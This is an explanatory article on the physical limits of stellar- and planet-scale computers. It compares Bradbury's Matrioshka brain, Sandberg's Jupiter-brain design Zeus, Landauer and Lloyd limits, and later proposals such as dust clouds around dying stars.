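The cryptographer Wei Dai thought that Bradbury had put too many functions in the same place. In a list post on 1 December 1999, Dai proposed a computing core that never erases bits but sends them to erasure sites at the edge of the civilisation or around black holes. The core could be a single supercooled sphere. He also complained that the computers in a Matrioshka brain pollute one another with waste heat.

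Bradbury replied the next day that each shell radiates only outwards, so it does not heat the ones inside. This is nearly true if the shells are far enough apart. An outer shell at 300 kelvins radiates back towards an inner one at 1,000 kelvins, but at less than 1% of the intensity of the inner shell's own radiation. Bradbury also objected that a single sphere would use all its power to pump coolant.

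Moving the erasure to colder sites would save energy but require vastly more material. Frank and Knight explain that the temperature in the Landauer limit is that of the place where the heat finally ends up, so cooling the computer does not by itself reduce the total energy needed. Sites that radiate to space at 3 kelvins could erase a hundred times as many bits per joule as sites at 300 kelvins. But each square metre of radiator would remove only a millionth as much entropy per second, because that rate is proportional to the cube of the temperature.

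Bradbury found the black holes "*very* interesting". Wei Dai (1997), in *the ultimate refrigerator*, had already suggested using them because they are far colder than empty space. A black hole with the Sun's mass has a temperature below a ten-millionth of a kelvin, and Dai estimated that erasing a bit there would take about 10^-31 joules. The economist Robin Hanson (1997), in a post under the same title, objected that erasing a bit produces one bit of entropy at any temperature, and that the real resource is the capacity to absorb entropy. Dai correctly answered that a colder sink can absorb more entropy for a given amount of energy.

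Sandberg liked the idea but noticed a more serious problem. The hole's limited area restricts how much entropy it can absorb per second. A solar-mass hole has a surface of about 110 square kilometres, and at its own temperature it can absorb only something like a hundred bits per second. Hotter waste goes in faster, but each bit then takes more energy, which removes the advantage. A swarm limited by bit erasure would need to get rid of 10^47 bits per second, so black holes could not absorb its waste.

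### Whether nesting helps

In a 2023 paper, Wright raised the more basic objection that a computer working at the Landauer limit gains nothing from nested shells. The number of bits it can erase depends on the difference between the entropy of the arriving starlight and the entropy of the heat that finally leaves. A single cold outer shell can use the whole difference. An inner shell uses part of it first and leaves less for the outer one, so the total stays the same. If the engines are less than perfect, inner shells reduce the total.

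Wright allows an exception for computers that use much more energy than the limit and need the same energy per operation at any temperature. Shells of these computers can reuse energy, because computing turns work into heat and the next shell can extract work from that heat. Wright calculates that five shells at the temperatures in the table could together do work equal to 3.56 times the star's output. The three warmest would provide 2.2 times the star's output, and a single shell at 300 kelvins would provide 0.95 times.

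Bradbury assumes that each instruction uses a fixed 10^-16 joules, so on his assumptions nesting would help. If rod logic has less friction at lower temperatures, nesting would help less.

Bradbury's claim that nesting raises energy use from 30% to between 80 and 90% is wrong in two ways. A single shell can use more than 30%, since even Wright's formula for a more practical engine gives 78% at 300 kelvins. The total for a nested set can also exceed 100%. Five or six shells would give Bradbury's range if each used up 30% of the energy reaching it and passed on the rest. But a computer releases all the energy it uses as heat, so five shells at 30% each would do work equal to 150% of the star's output.

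Saving material is a stronger reason to prefer a single small shell. A shell at 1,000 kelvins has less than 1% of the area of one at 300 kelvins, yet it can extract 88% as much work. At the Landauer limit, it would do about a quarter as much computing. Wright finds that doubling the mass of a large shell increases its rate of computing by only about 20%, and that builders with little material should place that material as close to the star as it can survive.

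An editor named Chris made a similar objection on the talk page of Wikipedia's *Matrioshka brain* article, recommending one sphere between the orbits of Mercury and Venus. Bradbury replied that his design had five to ten layers because it used all the available materials, each where its properties suited it. He expected the inner layers to do most of the computing and the outer ones to store most of the information. He thus largely conceded the point about computing, but he gave the outer shells a purpose that Wright's comparison leaves out, since storing data takes material but very little power.

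## Comparison with Sandberg's Jupiter brains and later physical limits

A civilisation that wanted a huge memory and quick communication more than raw computing power might build one cold sphere instead of shells around a star. Sandberg (1999) worked out the properties of such a sphere in *The physics of information processing superobjects*. Hanson announced the paper to the Extropians in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism* (1999) in late December, but an earlier version already existed when Bradbury called Jupiter brains obsolete that July.

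Like Bradbury, Sandberg kept motives out of the calculation. He assumed that physics constrains intelligent beings whatever their goals, culture or technology. He reviewed the limits on density, speed, size, energy and communication, then sketched example machines.

### Density, size and delay

The lecture notes *Matrioshka Brains*, which draw on Sandberg's paper and share a title with Bradbury's manuscript, estimate that a diamond-like solid could store about 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre. That is about one bit per 180 atoms, a cautious estimate, since DNA stores a bit in a few dozen atoms. The notes give 10^30 bits per cubic centimetre for white dwarf matter and 10^40 for neutron star matter. The neutron star figure would require storing about 60 bits in every neutron, which nobody knows how to do.

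Speed also depends on the material. Molecular devices need at least about 10^-15 seconds per step, because faster steps involve enough energy to break chemical bonds. Devices made of nuclear matter might take 10^-24 seconds.

Gravity limits the size of a solid computer. The pressure at the centre of a uniform sphere is

P = (2 pi / 3) G ρ^2 R^2

where G is the gravitational constant, ρ the density and R the radius. Diamond's chemical bonds hold about 2 x 10^11 joules per cubic metre, and the pressure reaches the equivalent value at a radius of about 11,000 kilometres. The notes put the limit at 10,000. A diamond sphere as large as Jupiter would have forty times that pressure at its centre, so a Jupiter brain built this way has to be much smaller than Jupiter.

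For communication, Sandberg compared the time a signal takes to cross the machine with the time one processing step takes:

S = D / (t v)

Here D is the machine's size, t the time per step and v the signal speed. A human brain is about 10 centimetres across, with steps of a millisecond and signals at 100 metres per second, so S is 1. A machine with a low S can work as one unit. When S is high, each part completes many steps before signals arrive from the others, and the machine behaves more like a society of computers.

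### Zeus

Sandberg's main example is Zeus, a sphere of nearly solid diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. intechcompany's *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* (2021) gives its mass as 1.8 times the Earth's, which is what a diamond sphere of that size would weigh. Zeus would compute with reversible circuits made of quantum dots, tiny traps that hold single electrons, and store data in molecules. A separate shield around the sphere would block radiation and carry the radiators, and fusion reactors outside the shield would supply power.

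Sandberg put Zeus's processors and memory in a surface layer 1.35 kilometres deep, like the cortex of a brain, and filled the interior with optical links. The links take up almost all of the volume and the layer only about 0.05%, even though he assumed a sparse network, in which only 1% of the links are long-range and a message between distant nodes passes through a few others on the way.

If every node needs the same number of long links, and those links lengthen as the sphere grows, the wiring per node grows in proportion to the radius. Doubling the radius gives eight times the volume but only about four times as many nodes, so the layer stays roughly the same depth. This helps with cooling, because the amount of computing grows no faster than the surface that gets rid of the heat.

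If the whole layer were memory at 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre, it would hold about 1.4 x 10^45 bits. In April 2000, Sandberg told the list that replaying a billion years of the Earth's biosphere might involve 10^30 to 10^32 bits. Zeus could store even the larger amount more than ten trillion times.

Bradbury planned a much smaller memory for the Matrioshka brain. He wanted to store data in circulating beams of light, which need very little material, and estimated a capacity of 10^15 to 10^27 terabytes, or at most 8 x 10^39 bits. If the builders used his 10^26 kilograms of material for solid memory, it could hold thousands of times as much data as Zeus, so Zeus's larger memory reflects a difference in design, not an inherent advantage of planets.

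Zeus's advantage is its short signal delay. Light crosses its 18,000 kilometres in 0.06 seconds, but takes half an hour to cross a 300-kelvin shell around the Sun. At a billion processor steps per second, S, the number of steps completed during one crossing, is about 6 x 10^7 for Zeus and nearly 2 x 10^12 for the shell. A thought that needed 100 successive crossings would take six seconds in Zeus and two days in the shell. Glass fibres would slow Zeus's signals somewhat, though Sandberg also considered sending them through vacuum.

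The paper also describes, more speculatively, a computer surrounding a star and one made of neutron-star matter. It discusses quantum computers, black holes as processors, and wormholes as communication links under the heading "exotica".

### Bradbury's case against Jupiter brains

Bradbury first objected that a planet-sized object would melt if it used a star's whole output. He was right, because a body the size of Jupiter would need a surface at about 18,000 kelvins, three times as hot as the Sun's, to radiate the Sun's power. At 3,600 kelvins, which Sandberg later took as the melting point of molecular matter, it could radiate only about 0.15% of the Sun's output.

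Some list members had ignored this constraint. A May 1999 post in the thread *Jupiter brain substrate* estimated that a Jupiter brain one-tenth filled with nanocomputers could perform 10^43 MIPS (10^49 instructions per second). At Drexler's 10^-16 joules per instruction, that machine would need the power output of 2.6 million Suns.

Bradbury also objected to the power needed for cooling, writing in December 1999 that a planet-sized computer would use "99.999+%" of its power to circulate coolant. He was extrapolating from Drexler's one-centimetre machine, where pumping already takes tens of per cent of the power, and he gave no calculation. The objection is strong against a solid ball of processors running at full power, because the coolant would have to travel thousands of kilometres. It is much weaker against Zeus, whose processors all lie within 1.35 kilometres of the surface and can run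 as slowly as the cooling requires.

Bradbury and Sandberg discussed Zeus on 13 August 1999. Bradbury had wondered whether some of the planets astronomers had begun finding around other stars might be supercomputers, but he could not see why a civilisation would build them and let most of its star's energy escape. The only reason Sandberg could think of was that "they don't care". He suggested that they might turn all the available matter into computers like Zeus and find that these needed less than the star's output. Later that day he added that builders would want a compact machine because light is slow compared with computing. He admitted that cooling was a problem, and said he had just given Zeus a reflective shield facing the nearest star.

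Bradbury replied that Sandberg had conflated two goals, storing information and producing it. Because producing information takes energy, he thought Sandberg had to explain why a civilisation would not want to produce as much as it could.

Bradbury had considered a sphere with direct links between all its nodes, and he explained the same day why he had given it up. Each node would need more than 10^19 transmitters and receivers, made from scarce elements such as gallium and indium. He also worried that up to 10^38 light beams crossing at the centre would interfere with one another or even turn into matter. The worry about matter was probably unnecessary, because a photon of visible light has only about a 250,000th of the energy that each of two colliding photons would need to create an electron and its antiparticle. The shortage of materials was a better reason, and he settled on a mesh in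 which nodes pass messages to their neighbours. Sandberg's sparse network also avoids most of the problem.

But Bradbury granted that structures like Zeus may be the best choice for optimising communication. In December he described a compromise, a group of cold planetoids that orbit a star and use much less than its full output. He thought this reasonable for problems that depend on communication. He concluded that the best architecture depends on what one is thinking about.

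With the same processors, Bradbury's swarm would compute more than Zeus, but its signals would take longer to cross it. Zeus's bare surface at 300 kelvins can radiate 4.7 x 10^17 watts, enough for about 5 x 10^33 instructions per second with Drexler's technology. Bradbury's swarm would perform 200 million times as many. A signal could cross Zeus in 1/30,000 of the time it would take to cross a 300-kelvin shell. On Bradbury's corrected brain estimate, Zeus would still have 260 million times the computing capacity of six billion people.

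### Sandberg's second look

Sandberg returned to the problem in a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, and was less optimistic. A sphere that produces P watts of heat per cubic metre and cools only by radiating from its surface at temperature T can have a radius of at most

R = 3 σ T^4 / P

At 3,600 kelvins, a ball of material with the power density of a modern processor could have a radius of at most 29 centimetres. With the power density of a human brain, its radius could reach 2 kilometres. Quantum-dot logic at full speed produces about 62,000 watts of heat per cubic metre, which limits the radius to 470 metres.

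Running reversible processors slowly reduces the heat problem, as it does for rod logic. At 3% of full speed, quantum dots produce a thousandth of the heat, so the radius can grow a thousandfold to 470 kilometres. The sphere then has a billion times the volume and does about 30 million times as much computing. However, it needs a billion times as much material and is less unified, because it contains more regions whose parts can stay in step only with each other.

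By these figures, Zeus would have to think slowly to limit its heat. If its whole outer layer were quantum-dot logic running at full speed, the surface would have to reach about 6,200 kelvins to shed the heat. At 3% of full speed, the surface would be at 1,100 kelvins, and to stay at 300 kelvins the processors would have to run at about 0.2% of full speed. Larger radiators would allow higher speeds.

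The pipes that carry coolant out to larger radiators take up room, and Sandberg calculated how much of a sphere they would leave for computing. For quantum dots running at full speed in a sphere one kilometre in radius, his formula gives about 0.5%. (The post gives about 0.1%, apparently by mistake.) At 3% of full speed, the share rises to 86%. In a sphere the size of Zeus, it would be about 0.05% even at that lower speed, the same share that the wiring leaves. The formula omits the power needed to run the pumps, so it does not answer Bradbury's objection.

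The post also gives limits on bit erasure, which are about 2.3 times too high because Sandberg used the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural one. More importantly, he allowed a planet-sized machine at 3 kelvins the same 1 to 10 watts per cubic metre as one at 3,600 kelvins. To shed that much heat, the colder machine would need a radiator wider than Neptune's orbit, and it would keep most of the benefit of being compact only if the radiator were separate from the computer.

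Sandberg concluded that a planet-sized system would have to be reversible or mostly passive storage, and that asteroid-sized computers are far easier to build. This is close to Bradbury's position. In a 2024 StatNano article, Sandberg and Wright both expect a solid planet-sized computer to overheat or collapse, and favour a swarm.

Zeus also depends on reliable reversible hardware. One old proposal was to compute with particles that collide like billiard balls and lose no energy. According to 4gravitons' *Bonus info for Reversible Computing and Megastructures* (2025), a few stray photons from a distant star could have disrupted the early versions. Researchers have since found ways around the difficulty of coordinating the balls, and some groups are experimenting with superconducting circuits.

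### Lloyd's limit

Seth Lloyd asked in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) how fast any computer could run, whatever its design. A quantum system takes time to change from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart, and the more energy it has, the less time it needs. A system with average energy E can make at most

operations per second = 2E / (pi ħ)

such changes, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 x 10^-34 joule-seconds. One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc^2, or 9 x 10^16 joules. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, could therefore perform 5.4 x 10^50 operations per second.

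For Bradbury's 10^26 kilograms, the formula gives about 5 x 10^76, about 34 powers of ten above his figure. Part of the difference comes from the unit, because Bradbury's processor instruction involves a great many changes of quantum state. Most of it comes from counting all the energy in the computer's mass. Science News' *Going to digital extremes* explains that the fastest laptop would turn its whole mass into energy during its only run. In a passage reproduced in *Ultimate limits to computation* (2009), Lloyd's paper puts the laptop's temperature at around 10^9 kelvins and likens the laptop to a small piece of the Big Bang.

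No solid material could hold such a machine together. If its energy were radiation and the walls let it out, the radiation would escape at about 4 x 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun, and be gone in less than a billionth of a second. Perfect mirrors would keep the radiation in, but then the laptop could not expel the entropy produced by correcting its errors, and the errors would accumulate.

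Kurian (2025) points out that nearly all the energy in existing computers is locked up in mass and only a tiny fraction takes part in logic. A silicon chip uses billions of electrons to register a single bit. Removing this redundancy would make the chip less reliable.

A computer that stays solid has a much lower limit. Diamond's bonds hold about 7 electronvolts per atom, less than a billionth of the energy in a carbon atom's mass. If the logic could use only that energy, the limit for 10^26 kilograms would fall to about 4 x 10^67 changes of state per second. The need to remove heat would lower it much further. Lloyd's formula sets an upper limit on what Bradbury's machine could do, but it is no reason to think that a better design could come close to that limit.

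### Dying stars and the far future

The astronomers Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams and their colleagues started from the growing energy demand of today's computers. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) reports their estimate that artificial computing uses about 35 billion watts, or 2 x 10^-7 of the power in the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If exponential growth continued, in roughly a century computing would need more power than the whole biosphere uses.

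Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) describes a proposal to move computation to stars near the end of their lives. These stars swell up and blow off thick winds, which would supply carbon-rich molecules and silicate dust as building material, while the star supplied the energy. The dust would form a "dynamical computer", a computing cloud like the intelligent one in Fred Hoyle's 1957 novel.

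Their estimate is about 3 x 10^50 bits per second. The Landauer limit gives the same number for a star 10,000 times as bright as the Sun and dust at about 1,300 kelvins. The speed thus comes from the brighter star, and the cloud would compute less per watt than a cooler swarm at the same limit. A star stays that bright for roughly a million years and in that time releases about as much energy as the Sun does in ten billion years, so the builders would get their computing sooner but not much more of it in total.

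Over a long enough time, the total amount of computation matters more than its speed. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, divided the energy available to a civilisation by the Landauer limit to find the most bits it could ever erase. This number is finite for any finite region. The Sun's output over ten billion years, used at 300 kelvins, could erase about 4 x 10^64 bits. The total is larger at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling. But because its expansion is accelerating, theory predicts that its temperature will never fall below about 2 x 10^-30 kelvins.

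Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic used this to explain why astronomers see no aliens. Advanced civilisations might be dormant, saving their energy for a colder era when it would allow 10^30 times as much computation. Wiblin and Harris (2018) presented the idea in *Where are the aliens?*, a podcast interview with Sandberg, and added a note the next year that a new paper strongly disputed it. In that paper, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel replied that a computer need not send its entropy to the cosmic background. Today's universe contains plenty of matter that is far from its maximum entropy and can absorb one bit for each bit erased, and waiting does not improve that ratio. If they are right, a civilisation would gain far less than a factor of 10^30 by leaving its star's energy unused.

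### The estimates side by side

The results in the table count different operations, so a larger number does not always mean a more capable computer.

| Machine | Power or mass | Temperature | Operation | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus-sized sphere with Drexler's processors | 4.7 x 10^17 W | 300 K | Instruction | 5 x 10^33 per second | Design estimate, reconstructed |
| Silicon swarm (Eddison and colleagues) | The Sun's output | Not specified | Floating-point operation | 10^36 per second | Design estimate |
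| Bradbury's Matrioshka brain | 10^26 W | Hot inner shells to cold outer ones | Instruction | 10^42 per second | Design estimate |
| Swarm at the Landauer limit | 4 x 10^26 W | 300 K | Bit erasure | 10^47 per second | Upper bound |
| Jupiter brain packed with nanocomputers (May 1999 post) | Would need 10^33 W | Ignored | Instruction | 10^49 per second | Estimate from volume, impossible to cool |
| Dust around a dying star (Laughlin, Adams and colleagues) | About 4 x 10^30 W | About 1,300 K | Bit erasure | 3 x 10^50 per second | Proposal that assumes the Landauer limit |
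| Lloyd's laptop | 1 kg | About 10^9 K | Change of quantum state | 5 x 10^50 per second | Upper bound |
| Lloyd's formula for Bradbury's material | 10^26 kg | Depends on volume | Change of quantum state | 5 x 10^76 per second | Upper bound |
| Ćirković and Radujkov's formula for the Sun's lifetime output | 1.2 x 10^44 J | 300 K | Bit erasure | 4 x 10^64 in total | Upper bound |
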